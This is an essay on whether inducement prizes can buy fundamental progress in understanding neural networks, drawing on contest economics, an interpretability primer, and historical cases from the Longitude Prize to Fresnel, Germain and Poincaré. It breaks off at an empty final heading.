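# Can inducement prizes buy fundamental progress in understanding neural networks?

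## What a prize pays for, and what it would mean to understand a neural network

An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises to whoever reaches a stated goal, and pays only if someone reaches it. Governments, scientific academies, newspapers and rich individuals have offered such prizes since at least the eighteenth century. Napoleon's government offered 12,000 francs for a better way of preserving food for its armies. In 1809 it awarded the money to Nicolas François Appert, whose method of heating food in sealed jars became the basis of modern canning. In 1919 the hotel owner Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927.

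A recognition prize, such as the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal, rewards work already done, and nobody announces a goal for it beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions*, a survey of prizes that US agencies run, makes the same distinction between recognition and inducement prizes. The economist Heidi Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, uses the terms "targeted" and "blue-sky" prizes.

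Sponsors now offer prizes for explaining neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, whose inner workings even their makers understand poorly. Martian, a company that works on the problem, has offered $1 million. A sponsor can inspect a jar of preserved food or watch a plane land, but it is less clear that one can buy an explanation.

### Who pays when the work fails

Most research money comes through salaries, grants and patents rather than prizes. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly on selling the invention. Economists call salaries and grants "push" funding because they pay for effort, and patents and prizes "pull" funding because they reward results.

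| | Who picks the method | Who bears the cost of failure | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Employer and employee | Employer | Every month, whatever the result |
| Grant | Researcher proposes, funder approves | Funder | Before and during the work |
| Patent | Inventor | Inventor | After the invention, if customers buy it |
| Inducement prize | Entrant | Each entrant | After someone meets the goal |
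| Recognition prize | Researcher | Whoever funded the work | Often years later, with no promise |

*Prizes for Technological Innovation* (Kalil, 2006) uses the X-33, a test vehicle for a reusable spacecraft, to show what push funding can cost. NASA paid Lockheed Martin more than $900 million to build it, then cancelled the programme over problems with the vehicle's fuel tanks. No one expected the company to return the money. If NASA had offered a prize instead, it would have kept the money, though Lockheed might well have declined to enter.

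Orteig's contest shows the benefit of leaving the method open. Kalil writes that the conventional wisdom was that the crossing needed a heavy plane with several engines and a large crew. Lindbergh flew alone in a plane with one engine. A committee awarding grants in 1919 would probably have funded the heavy plane.

Entrants, however, need funding before they can do the work. Kalil points out that a prize for a breakthrough in particle physics would fail if physicists had to raise billions for an accelerator before they could compete. Theory is cheaper, but theorists still need an income for the years the work takes. A theory prize is therefore likely to supplement a salary or grant, and to affect what researchers work on more than whether they can work at all. Prizes are also small compared with university research spending. Williams cites a 2009 estimate of $1 to 2 billion for the entire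 prize sector, against the $55 billion that US universities spent on research that year.

### Who enters

Suppose an entrant has a chance *p* of winning a prize *W*, and that trying costs *c*. On money alone, entry makes sense when

*p* × *W* > *c*.

If ten equally good entrants compete for a $1 million prize, each has a 10 percent chance of winning, worth $100,000. If entering costs $80,000, each gains $20,000 on average. With twenty entrants, each one's chance drops to 5 percent, worth $50,000, and each loses $30,000 on average. Entering is worthwhile with twelve entrants, when each chance is worth $83,333, but not with thirteen, when it is worth $76,923. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, find the same limit in a formal model. Everyone enters only if the number of potential entrants times the cost of one attempt is below the prize. Above that limit, each potential entrant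 stays out some of the time.

This arithmetic assumes that somebody will win, but nobody may win a prize for a hard scientific problem. If there is an even chance that the prize goes unclaimed, ten equal rivals each have a 5 percent chance of winning, which discourages them as much as ten more competitors would. The value of *p* is also a guess, because hardly anyone can estimate the odds of finding a theory that does not yet exist in the way an engineer can estimate the odds of building a lighter engine.

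Entrants also choose how much to spend. Corchón's *The theory of contests* analyzes the standard model, in which each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. With *n* equal rivals, each spends (*n* − 1)*W*/*n*², where *W* is the prize. For a $1 million prize, ten rivals spend $90,000 each and twenty spend $47,500 each. Total spending rises only from $900,000 to $950,000, so a sponsor who doubles the field gets twice as many attempts with about half the spending on each. Each entrant's average gain falls from $10,000 to $2,500, so outside offers matter a good deal. If every entrant could clear $40,000 elsewhere, only five would remain in the contest in the same model.

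Research often consists of separate tries, some lucky, and the effect of adding rivals is then harder to predict. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, each rival pays for one try at a time, decides whether to stop, and submits a result. The best result wins. Suppose a try costs $10,000, the prize is $1 million and tries are unlimited. Ten rivals will each hold out for a result in the top 10 percent of what a try can produce, while twenty will settle for the top 20 percent. If the rules cap the number of tries and each is cheap, extra rivals can make everyone hold out for a better result. Taylor concluded in *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995) that effort falls as contestants join, but Ozdenoren and Erkurt trace that result to a term missing from the derivation. The effect of more rivals also depends on skill. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*,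 Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti found that across 755 software contests, most contestants did worse with more rivals, while the most skilled did better.

These models account only for money. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a review from an organisation that designs and runs prizes, stresses that teams often compete for a mark of quality that brings later work and investment. An academic may value recognition from colleagues more than the prize money. This recognition raises the effective value of *W*, but only if colleagues respect the contest.

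### Writing the rule before the answer exists

A sponsor has to publish the winning condition before anyone knows what the answer looks like. This is easy for a flight to Paris, but Kalil thinks it may be impossible for fundamental research, because the outcomes are "unknowable or difficult to quantify in advance". The National Research Council also warned in *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007) that many topics have no sensible winning conditions, and that prizes may be less suited than grants to advancing basic understanding. The council presented these points as hypotheses because so little evidence existed.

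Sponsors can broadly choose between a target rule and a judged prize. A target rule is a winning condition that a measurement, a program or a proof check can settle. In a judged prize, a panel chooses the winner by its own assessment. A target rule leaves little room for dispute, but it commits the sponsor to the understanding of the problem it had when it announced the prize. A panel can recognise something nobody foresaw, but entrants must trust its judgment. According to Challenge Works, rigid rules leave no scope to adapt to an unexpected discovery, while rules that keep changing drive contestants away.

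A target can also miss what the sponsor wanted. In 1992 a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specification the next year, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Too few people wanted the refrigerator for Whirlpool to reach that number, and Williams recounts that the company never received the prize.

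Alberto Galasso, Matthew Mitchell and Gábor Virág described this problem in general terms in a 2018 paper, which Challenge Works summarises. A prize's rules can measure only some qualities of an invention, so entrants have good reason to neglect the others. The paper proposes letting winners keep their patents, so that the market pays for the qualities the rules leave out. This remedy works poorly for theory, because nobody can patent a theorem or a scientific concept, and sales don't show whether an explanation is good. The remaining reward is reputation, which grows slowly as other researchers find the idea useful.

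The difficulty is greatest for conceptual progress, meaning here a new definition, theory, proof method or representation that others use on problems outside the contest. Engineering progress means better performance on a stated task from building, combining or tuning known ideas. Martian draws a similar contrast in arguing that people can build bridges without Newton's laws, but that building more bridges will not lead them to the combustion engine. One piece of work can contain both kinds of progress, but a score usually measures only the engineering.

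A new concept can also change the question. In 1850 many doctors blamed cholera on foul air. A sponsor who agreed with them might have offered a prize for the best way to clean a city's air, and whoever discovered that contaminated water spreads the disease would have won nothing. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a sponsor can fix the statement to be proved and accept any valid proof. The Wolfskehl Prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem worked that way, but it paid for the proof, and any new concepts in it were a by-product.

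### Having the weights without the explanation

A neural network is a program made almost entirely of arithmetic. Its inputs are numbers that represent, for example, the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence. They pass through a series of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the total, often "replace a negative total with zero". The result is called the neuron's activation. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is −2, so the activation is 0. With the same inputs and weights 1 and 1, the activation is 5. Activations change with the input, while the weights normally stay fixed once training ends.

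A training algorithm, not an engineer, sets a neural network's weights. It usually starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the network's errors on examples. A large language model has billions of weights. Someone who has them all can compute the output for any input, yet may have no idea why the network produces that output, or what it would do with an input nobody has tried. Chris Olah, a founder of the field that studies this, compares understanding a network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where every instruction is visible but the programmer's names and comments are gone.

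Size is only part of what makes neural networks hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a set of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center, a research group that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks. One of them takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. It has 432 weights: 16 for the input, 256 that connect its 16 neurons to one another from step to step, and 160 that produce the answer. The group put substantial effort into this network but failed to understand it fully. The largest network it believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

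Interpretability research studies what a trained network computes internally and why it produces the outputs it does. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers mostly try to identify features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents something, such as a concept or a property of the text. A circuit is a group of features, linked by weights, that carries out a step of the computation. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Martian objects that this circuit explains one narrow template and does not extend to working out what pronouns refer to in realistic text.

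Features are hard to find because a concept need not have its own neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a toy example: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A thousand neurons form 499,500 such pairs. Many researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the activations into separate features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from ordinary neurons can have as few active parts as circuits built from autoencoder features. If a sponsor had based a prize rule on autoencoder features a few years ago, the prize would now depend on a unit of explanation that researchers dispute.

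The goal has no agreed definition either. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal account yet of what counts as a "mechanistic description". Hilton attributes part of the neglect of small networks to confusion over the words "explanation" and "full understanding". Several groups have proposed formal criteria, but they have not yet turned "explain this network" into a target that a program could check.

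### Five questions for judging a prize

The same questions apply to a clock for ships, a theorem and a neural network:

1. What was the rule for winning?
2. Who could check that an entry met it?
3. What won?
4. Did others use the winner's ideas outside the contest?
5. Would the work have happened without the prize?

The working test for conceptual progress is whether people use an idea outside the contest. That use takes time to appear, sometimes decades, so any verdict on a recent prize is provisional. The test also applies to losing entries, which may contain a better idea than the winner's.

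The hardest question to settle is whether the work would have happened anyway. Williams calls this the fundamental evaluation problem because it requires estimating how research would have gone without the prize, and Challenge Works still finds few studies that do this convincingly. For a single historical prize, the clues are usually indirect: whether the winner had started before the announcement, who funded the work before the prize was awarded, and whether someone who never entered was close to the same result.

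## The Longitude Prize of 1714: a clock and a theory of the Moon

A navigator in 1700 could find latitude, the distance north or south of the equator, from the height of the Sun at noon or of the Pole Star at night. Longitude, the position east or west, was much harder to find because the navigator had to know the time in two places at once. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so noon on a ship 15 degrees west of London comes an hour after noon in London. The Sun gave the ship's local time, but no clock of the period could keep London time on a rolling ship. In 1707 a British fleet mistook its course, struck rocks off the Isles of Scilly and lost about 2,000 men.

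In 1714, two mathematicians, William Whiston and Humphrey Ditton, persuaded Parliament to offer a reward for finding longitude at sea. They hoped to win it with a scheme in which ships anchored at known longitudes would fire signals into the sky at set times. Parliament opened the reward to everyone and allowed any method. The Longitude Act, transcribed in part in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3*, offered £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree, £15,000 for two thirds of a degree, and £20,000 for half a degree. The top sum equalled more than 600 years of wages for a skilled tradesman, according to *Book spotlight* (2025), a newsletter article from the American Institute of Physics.

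The most promising methods were already old. One used a clock that kept home time, and another used the Moon. Isaac Newton called the known methods "true in the theory, but difficult to execute". Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) treats this remark as important for understanding the Act. Parliament could set a target for the prize because it knew what a solution had to do and roughly how one might work.

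### From degrees to seconds

The Earth turns one degree in four minutes, so a half-degree error in longitude corresponds to a clock error of two minutes. Shipping Wonders of the World, a popular maritime history, gives the length of the test voyage as six weeks. Two minutes over 42 days is just under three seconds a day. This limit applies only to unpredictable errors, because if a clock loses exactly ten seconds every day, the navigator can add them back.

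The Moon can serve as a clock because it moves against the stars by about 13 degrees a day. An astronomer calculates in advance where it will be at each hour of Greenwich time. A sailor measures the angle between the Moon and a star, corrects it for the observer's position and the bending of light by the air, and looks up the matching Greenwich time. But in the four minutes the Earth takes to turn one degree, the Moon moves only about 2.2 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). The full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.

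| Reward | Error allowed in longitude | Clock error after six weeks | Clock error per day | Error in the Moon's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1 degree | 4 min | 5.7 s | 2.2 arcminutes |
| £15,000 | 2/3 degree | 2 min 40 s | 3.8 s | 1.5 arcminutes |
| £20,000 | 1/2 degree | 2 min | 2.9 s | 1.1 arcminutes |

The last column has to cover both the astronomer's tables and the sailor's measurement.

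### Harrison's clocks and the Board's money

The clockmaker John Harrison had institutional support for decades, most of it from the Board of Longitude, which supposedly obstructed him. Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995) made him famous as a lone genius whom the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne schemed to defeat, but historians have objected to both portraits (Oxford University Press, 2020).

That body was the Board of Longitude, although the Act only named commissioners to judge proposals and did not set up a board. *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) argues that Parliament never intended a standing committee. The commissioners first met as a group in 1737, and in the 23 years before that they individually rejected more than a hundred weak proposals. Over the next two decades they mainly approved money for particular inventors, notably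 Harrison and Whiston. *The Early Commissioners in Transition* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes their relations with Harrison as cordial at first.

The Act allowed up to £2,000 for promising work that had not yet met the target. Harrison, who had begun developing sea clocks in the 1720s, received payments from the commissioners over about three decades. These advances worked like grants, and Works in Progress argues that they mattered more than the £20,000 prize because inventors lacked money for trials more than motivation. Harrison's case supports this. He built three large sea clocks before he finished H4, a watch, in 1759, and few craftsmen could have financed that much work on the chance of a prize.

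H4 sailed for Jamaica in 1761. According to *Longitude and Chronometers of the 18th Century* (Gould, 1995), its reading disagreed with the ship's reckoning on the way, and the captain, Digges, offered odds of five to one that the watch was wrong. He kept to the course anyway and sighted the Madeira islands the next morning. The law-firm consultancy Adam Smith, Esq. (2013) gives H4's error on arrival as 5.1 seconds, less than a twentieth of the two minutes allowed.

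The commissioners did not pay the full reward. Besides being accurate, a solution had to be "practicable and useful at sea" (quoted in Cambridge Digital Library's account of the Board's papers). They had reason to want more evidence, since one voyage tests a watch only once. A poor watch that was equally likely to finish anywhere from ten minutes slow to ten minutes fast would still finish within two minutes of the correct time, and so meet the £20,000 standard, one time in five. Even an excellent watch might be impossible for anyone else to copy, in which case it would help only one ship.

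For a second trial, Maskelyne travelled to Barbados to establish the island's longitude, so the commissioners could check the watch against it. He also tested the rival lunar method on the voyage, so Harrison had some grounds for suspicion. In *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767), Harrison accused Maskelyne, by then Astronomer Royal, of suppressing facts about the watch. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider argument over what counted as an adequate trial, how much Harrison had to disclose and whether others could reproduce the watch. Baker, Dunn and colleagues argue that the Board became a standing institution, with regular meetings and a secretary, largely in response to these disputes.

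Harrison explained the mechanism to a committee in 1765 and received half of the top reward, according to History of Information's *The British Government Provides Financial Incentive for Finding the Longitude at Sea*. He received the rest in 1773, after the king intervened. Another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, copied H4, and James Cook took the copy on a later voyage. The legal study *Law and Longitude* concludes that the Board's interpretation of the statute was reasonable and that the popular account is unfair to it. However, the commissioners settled what "practicable" required only after they had a watch to evaluate, so the contest was partly a judged prize, even though its accuracy limits were a target rule.

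H4 was mainly engineering progress, since Harrison made an old principle work. Some of his devices found other uses. For example, he invented the bimetallic strip to correct a clock for temperature, and engineers later used it in thermostats.

The prize also left inventors free to take out patents, a combination that Galasso, Mitchell and Virág recommended on theoretical grounds three centuries later. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, built a dataset of marine chronometer inventors and found that they patented often. They argue that the prize drew key inventors into the field, that progress payments helped them invest in research, and that patents encouraged them to disclose their designs. An earlier version by Nicholas (2015), under the same title, adds that the timing of the payments did not systematically affect who entered or who patented.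 Patenting rose after the Board closed in 1828, as makers refined the chronometer step by step. The two versions are compatible, because a standing offer can attract people even if individual payments do not. But the inventors' records alone cannot show how many would have worked on sea clocks without the Act.

### The Moon and Newton's law

The lunar method needed better observations and better physics. Charles II had appointed John Flamsteed as royal astronomer in 1675, largely to solve the longitude problem, and Flamsteed made more than 28,000 observations with one instrument at Greenwich between 1689 and 1719. Newton wanted the data to test his theory of gravity. The Moon's path is hard to calculate because both the Earth and the Sun pull on it, and the equations for three such bodies have no simple exact solution. In 1731 Edmond Halley found that Newton's theory usually placed the Moon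 within 2 arcminutes of where he observed it (de Grijs, 2020, *A (not so) brief history of lunar distances*). Some errors reached 8 arcminutes, enough to put a ship's longitude off by more than three degrees.

The Moon's orbit is roughly an ellipse that slowly turns, completing a full circle in about nine years. Newton could account for only half of this motion, which seemed to contradict his law of gravity. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut kept getting a period of 18 years, and in November 1747 he told the Paris Academy of Sciences that the law needed an extra term. Leonhard Euler also thought the law needed correcting, but objected that Clairaut's term would give Mercury the wrong orbit. Jean le Rond d'Alembert suggested that a magnetic force acted on the Moon. *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion* (Bodenmann, 2010) traces the dispute through letters and academy records.

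Clairaut withdrew the proposal in May 1749, having discovered that the fault lay in the approximation. Mathematicians expressed the motion as a sum of terms and dropped those that looked too small to matter. In modern notation, let *m* be the length of the month divided by the length of the year, about 0.0748. The fraction of a full turn that the ellipse makes each month is

(3/4)*m*² + (225/32)*m*³ + further terms.

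The first term is about 0.0042, which gives a full turn in roughly 18 years. The second is about 0.0029 despite its extra factor of *m*, because its coefficient is large. Adding it shortens the period to about 10.5 years, and the further terms bring it close to the observed nine, so Newton's law had been right.

Clairaut kept the details to himself. Euler was eager to see them and proposed that the St Petersburg Academy offer its next prize for deciding whether Newton's theory explained every irregularity in the Moon's motion. Euler then served as a judge, and Clairaut's entry won. The academy printed it in 1752. Euler checked the calculations, used them to resume his own work, and published a lunar theory in 1753.

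This was conceptual progress, because the method also applied to problems other than the Moon's motion. *Clairaut, Euler and the figure of the Earth* (2022) lists a 1759 memoir in which Clairaut calculated how the Moon and planets disturb the Sun's apparent path, which reflects the Earth's orbit. He also calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet, and predicted its 1759 return to within about a month.

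### Mayer's tables

Tobias Mayer, an astronomer and mapmaker at Göttingen, produced the lunar tables that sailors could use. He worked out a theory of the Moon's motion, then fitted the sizes of its terms to observations instead of deriving them all. Bodenmann credited the theory to Euler, but Smith (2010), in *Mayer earned the lunar-table prize*, replied that Mayer had developed his own theory with the benefit of Euler's advice. *Between Theory and Observations* also rejects the idea that Mayer merely modified Euler's theory, and describes the scale of the fitting as unprecedented.

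Mayer's 1753 tables were the first to give the Moon's position within 2 arcminutes, enough to find a ship's longitude within about one degree, according to *A Cassini pamphlet against Delambre on lunar libration and other issues* (2025). Mayer then revised the tables, and James Bradley, the Astronomer Royal, compared the new version with more than 230 Greenwich observations. In 1756 Bradley reported that the revised tables generally gave the Moon's position within one arcminute, and that even the largest discrepancy would cause a longitude error of little more than half a degree.

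Accurate tables did not settle whether Newton's law explained the Moon. Tables can predict well even if the theory behind a term is incomplete, as long as the size of that term is set from observations. Clairaut argued in a letter to an English magazine that his and Euler's theories were more rigorous, and that Mayer's tables were accurate mainly because he used observations skilfully. Smith thinks Clairaut may have been right, but that the Admiralty would naturally care more about accuracy than rigour.

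The payments followed the same priority. In 1765 the British authorities granted £3,000 to the widow of Mayer, who had died in 1762, and £300 to Euler for theorems that had helped Mayer. The Board had considered giving the widow up to £5,000, and Clairaut's letter may have reduced the sum. Euler was surprised to receive anything. Clairaut, who had reconciled the Moon's motion with Newton's law, received his prize from St Petersburg.

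### Whether the prize caused the theory

Much of the work on lunar theory began before the Act or had other motives. Flamsteed and Newton started before 1714, and Euler was already thinking about the turning of the Moon's orbit in 1725. The Paris and St Petersburg academies offered their own prizes for work on celestial mechanics, sometimes worth several months' wages, and a strong reputation attracted students who paid for teaching. Mayer wanted good lunar tables for making maps. He doubted that the British would reward a foreigner, and his friends had to press him to submit his work.

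Longitude was still part of the motive. Bodenmann points out that Clairaut, Euler and d'Alembert all mentioned it in their writings, and that Euler repeatedly criticised the other two for failing to produce accurate tables. But navies and merchants would have valued a way to find longitude even without a British prize, and Spain, France and the Dutch Republic had offered rewards for one before 1714. Clairaut's correction would therefore probably have come at about the same time without the Longitude Act.

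The Board had a clearer effect on how the theory was later put to use. In 1765 experienced sailors told the Board that the lunar method worked but could take up to four hours, and that published tables would make it practical. The Board bought Mayer's papers, hired people to do the calculations and issued the first *Nautical Almanac*, for 1767, which listed the Moon's distance from chosen stars at three-hour intervals. Cook used the almanac on the *Endeavour* from 1768, when H4 was still the only sea watch of its kind and too precious to send. Many navigators still found their longitude by the Moon until chronometers became cheap and common in the middle of the nineteenth century.

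## Academy prizes for theory: Fresnel, Germain and Poincaré

The St Petersburg contest that Clairaut won followed rules common to European academies. Leading members chose a question, published it with a closing date, and later judged the entries. Entrants submitted unsigned memoirs headed by a motto, with their names in a sealed note that the academy opened after the judgment. *Patterns of Patronage* (Hanson 1998), an economist's study of how scientific societies spent their money, adds that judges could not compete and that breaking these rules would have caused public outrage.

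Academies typically promised a prize for the best contribution on a topic by a certain date, whereas the Longitude Act had set a level of accuracy that a winner had to reach. The academy prizes were therefore judged prizes, and an academy could keep the money or reopen the contest if the entries disappointed. Augustin-Jean Fresnel, Sophie Germain and Henri Poincaré all won such contests with theories that other researchers later used.

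### Fresnel and the bright spot

When light from a very small source casts a shadow, narrow bright and dark bands run alongside the shadow's edge, an effect called diffraction. Most French physicists of the 1810s thought that light was a stream of particles and that forces near the edge of an object bent the particles' paths. They had never used this idea to calculate where the bands should fall.

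In March 1817 the Paris Academy of Sciences made diffraction the subject of its physics prize for 1819, with entries due by August 1818. It asked for precise experiments and an account of how light rays move as they pass near objects. This wording suited the particle theory, which three of the five judges favoured: Pierre-Simon Laplace, Jean-Baptiste Biot and Siméon Denis Poisson. François Arago favoured waves. Photoniques (2019) counts the fifth judge, Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, on the wave side, though other histories call him uncommitted.

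Fresnel, a government road engineer, combined two older ideas about waves. Christiaan Huygens had proposed in the seventeenth century that every point on an advancing wave sends out a small wave of its own. Thomas Young had explained in 1801 that two waves reinforce each other when their crests arrive together, and cancel when a crest meets a trough. Fresnel supposed that an obstacle blocks some of Huygens's small waves, and that the light at any point behind it is the sum of those that get past.

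To calculate the sum, let *a* be the distance from the light source to the obstacle, *b* the distance from the obstacle to the point of interest, and *z* the distance along the wave from the straight line joining the source to that point. A small wave starting at *z* has to travel farther than one starting on the line, by about

*z*²(*a* + *b*)/(2*ab*).

If *a* and *b* are both one metre and *z* is one millimetre, the extra distance is a thousandth of a millimetre. That is about one and a half wavelengths of the red light Fresnel used, enough to turn a crest into a trough. Fresnel found that he could treat each small wave like a force and split it into two perpendicular parts. With *λ* for the wavelength, the totals are

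*X* = ∫ cos(π*z*²(*a* + *b*)/(*abλ*)) d*z* and *Y* = ∫ sin(π*z*²(*a* + *b*)/(*abλ*)) d*z*,

where the integrals cover only the unblocked part of the wave. The brightness is proportional to *X*² + *Y*². Exactly at the edge of the shadow of a long straight screen, for example, half the wave gets through. *X* and *Y* are then half their unobstructed values, and the light is a quarter as bright. Fresnel compared the predicted positions of the dark bands with his measurements for a straight edge, a slit and a narrow strip, and nearly all agreed within 1.5 percent.

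Poisson noticed that Fresnel's theory predicted a bright spot at the centre of a small round disc's shadow. Every point on the disc's rim is equally far from that centre, so the waves from the rim should arrive there in step and make it as bright as if the disc were not there. Poisson apparently meant this to discredit the theory, but Arago tried it with a disc two millimetres wide and saw the spot. According to Physics World, two people had noticed such a spot a century earlier without understanding it.

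The judges gave the bright spot only two sentences in their report, though it is popularly credited with winning Fresnel the prize and converting the Academy. A newsletter from the Académie des sciences itself repeats historians' view that the conversion was far from massive. Only one other person had entered, with a poor memoir, so the alternative to choosing Fresnel was to award no prize. Judges who believed light was made of particles could accept Fresnel's integrals as an accurate way to calculate how rays combine, and Biot taught the integrals that way. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell records that the Academy did not publish the winning memoir until 1826. In December of that year, the St Petersburg Academy was still offering a prize for answering objections to the wave theory.

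### Germain and the vibrating plates

Poisson had played a part in an earlier Paris contest. The physicist Ernst Chladni had become famous for sprinkling sand on metal or glass plates and stroking the edge with a violin bow. The sand collected in patterns along the lines where the plate stayed still. Napoleon saw a demonstration, and in 1809 the Academy's predecessor offered a prize for a mathematical theory of vibrating elastic surfaces that agreed with experiment. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, the leading mathematician in Paris, thought the problem needed a new kind of mathematics, which discouraged most people from trying.

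Sophie Germain, who had taught herself mathematics because women could not attend the universities, sent the only entry in 1811. The jury found her equation wrong. Lagrange, one of the judges, derived a better equation from her hypothesis, and the academy reopened the contest. Her 1813 entry earned only an honourable mention because the judges thought she had not justified the hypothesis. They reopened the contest again, and in January 1816 gave her the prize for her third entry, though they still expressed reservations.

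Germain's hypothesis concerned how strongly a bent plate pushes back. At any point a surface has a direction in which it curves most and, at right angles, one in which it curves least. If these curvatures are *κ*₁ and *κ*₂, she supposed that the elastic force depends on their sum. For small vibrations this leads to the equation

∂²*w*/∂*t*² + *c*(∂⁴*w*/∂*x*⁴ + 2∂⁴*w*/∂*x*²∂*y*² + ∂⁴*w*/∂*y*⁴) = 0,

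where *w* is the height of the plate at position (*x*, *y*) and time *t*, and *c* depends on its material and thickness. Engineers still use this equation for thin plates.

The hypothesis is nevertheless incomplete. In modern theory, the energy needed to bend a small piece of plate is proportional to

(*κ*₁ + *κ*₂)² − 2(1 − *ν*)*κ*₁*κ*₂,

where *ν* is a property of the material, about 0.3 for steel. Germain's idea amounts to keeping only the first part. If someone bends a steel sheet into a saddle, curving up one way and equally down the other, the first part is zero, so the sheet should offer no resistance. Real steel does resist. The missing part happens to drop out of the equation for the interior of the plate and affects only what happens at a free edge. Germain therefore had the right equation with the wrong conditions at the edge, and since Chladni's plates had free edges, her predictions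 did not match his patterns well. Gustav Kirchhoff supplied the correct conditions in 1850.

Half the sum of the two curvatures, now called the mean curvature, became a standard quantity in geometry, used for example to describe the shape of soap films. Laplace had used the same sum for liquid surfaces a few years before Germain. Her contribution was to make it the basis of a theory of elastic surfaces.

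### Poincaré's mistake

In 1885 the mathematician Gösta Mittag-Leffler organised a contest to mark the sixtieth birthday, in 1889, of King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway. The winning entry was to appear in *Acta Mathematica*, the journal he edited. Charles Hermite and Karl Weierstrass, who judged the entries with him, supplied four questions. The first extended the problem that had troubled Clairaut from three bodies to any number. Given several point masses that attract one another by Newton's law and never collide, entrants had to write the position of each as a series of known functions of time. The series had to converge, meaning that its total settles towards a definite value as more terms are added, at any future time. If nobody managed this, the jury could reward a complete solution to another problem in mechanics.

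Poincaré chose this question and won against eleven other entrants, according to *Topology and physics*. He studied a restricted case in which two heavy bodies circle each other and a third is too light to affect them, and he did not solve the general problem even for three bodies. He also proved that several series that astronomers had developed for the three-body problem often fail to converge, as *Instabilities and chaos in the classical three-body and three-rotor problems* (2020) explains. Such series can still give good predictions when cut off after a few terms, but they could not serve as an answer to the king's question.

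Poincaré's new method was to imagine a surface cutting across the light body's path and record only the points where the body passed through it. A rule, now called the return map, takes each crossing point to the next. An orbit that repeats exactly then becomes a single point that the map leaves fixed. If the orbit is unstable, two curves run through that point. Points on one curve move towards it with each crossing, and points on the other move away.

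In the winning version, Poincaré assumed that the outgoing curve eventually joined the incoming one to form a closed loop. *Poincaré Work on Celestial Mechanics* (2022) identifies this as the mistake. A closed loop would have confined the nearby motion, so Poincaré thought he had proved the system stable. While the journal was preparing the memoir for print, an editor, Edvard Phragmén, asked about passages he could not follow. In December 1889, almost a year after the award, Poincaré admitted the error. Mittag-Leffler recalled the printed copies and had them destroyed.

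The two curves normally cross instead of joining. The map takes each point where they cross to another point on both curves, so a single crossing leads to infinitely many more, and the curves have to fold back and forth to make them. Near this tangle, two almost identical starting points can lead to very different paths, behaviour scientists now call chaotic. If an error of one millimetre doubles with every orbit, for example, it exceeds 1,000 kilometres after thirty orbits. The laws of motion still determine the path exactly, but no one can measure the starting point well enough to predict the path for long.

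The corrected memoir appeared in 1890 at about twice the original length. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) notes that Poincaré had to pay the extra printing costs, which exceeded the prize. Return maps and crossing curves of this kind became standard tools for studying systems that change over time, including many unrelated to planets.

### What a strict rule would have refused

Poincaré's contest is the best evidence that a jury's discretion let theory win. Weierstrass accepted that the memoir did not fully answer the question, but the jury thought its methods opened a new era in celestial mechanics. Poincaré would not have won under a rule that required a full answer.

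The Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman found a convergent series for three bodies in papers of 1907 and 1909, and Qiudong Wang extended the result to any number of bodies in 1991. *Poincaré Work on Celestial Mechanics* therefore goes too far in concluding that the tangle showed the problem to have no solution. Sundman's series, however, converges so slowly that the number of terms needed for a useful prediction has millions of digits. If the rules had strictly required a solution, the judges would have had to reject the work that founded a field, and the prize would have gone a century later to a formula that astronomers cannot use.

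Germain would also have lost under a strict rule, because the academy wanted a theory that agreed with experiment and hers did not. Fresnel's case is less clear. He did not describe how rays move near an object, as the academy had asked, because in his theory the rays do not bend. But if the academy had promised the prize for predicting the positions of the bands within 2 percent, he would probably still have won. A target rule can reward a new theory when the theory makes better predictions and the sponsor has chosen the right thing to measure.

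Giving judges discretion also caused problems. Three eminent mathematicians approved Poincaré's false proof, although a strict check would have caught the error. Entries were not truly anonymous, because the judges could recognise Fresnel from the content of his memoir, and Hermite, one of Poincaré's judges, had taught him. The academy elected Poisson a member in 1812, while Germain's contest was still open. Members could not compete, but he presented his own theory of elastic surfaces in 1814.

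### What the contests added

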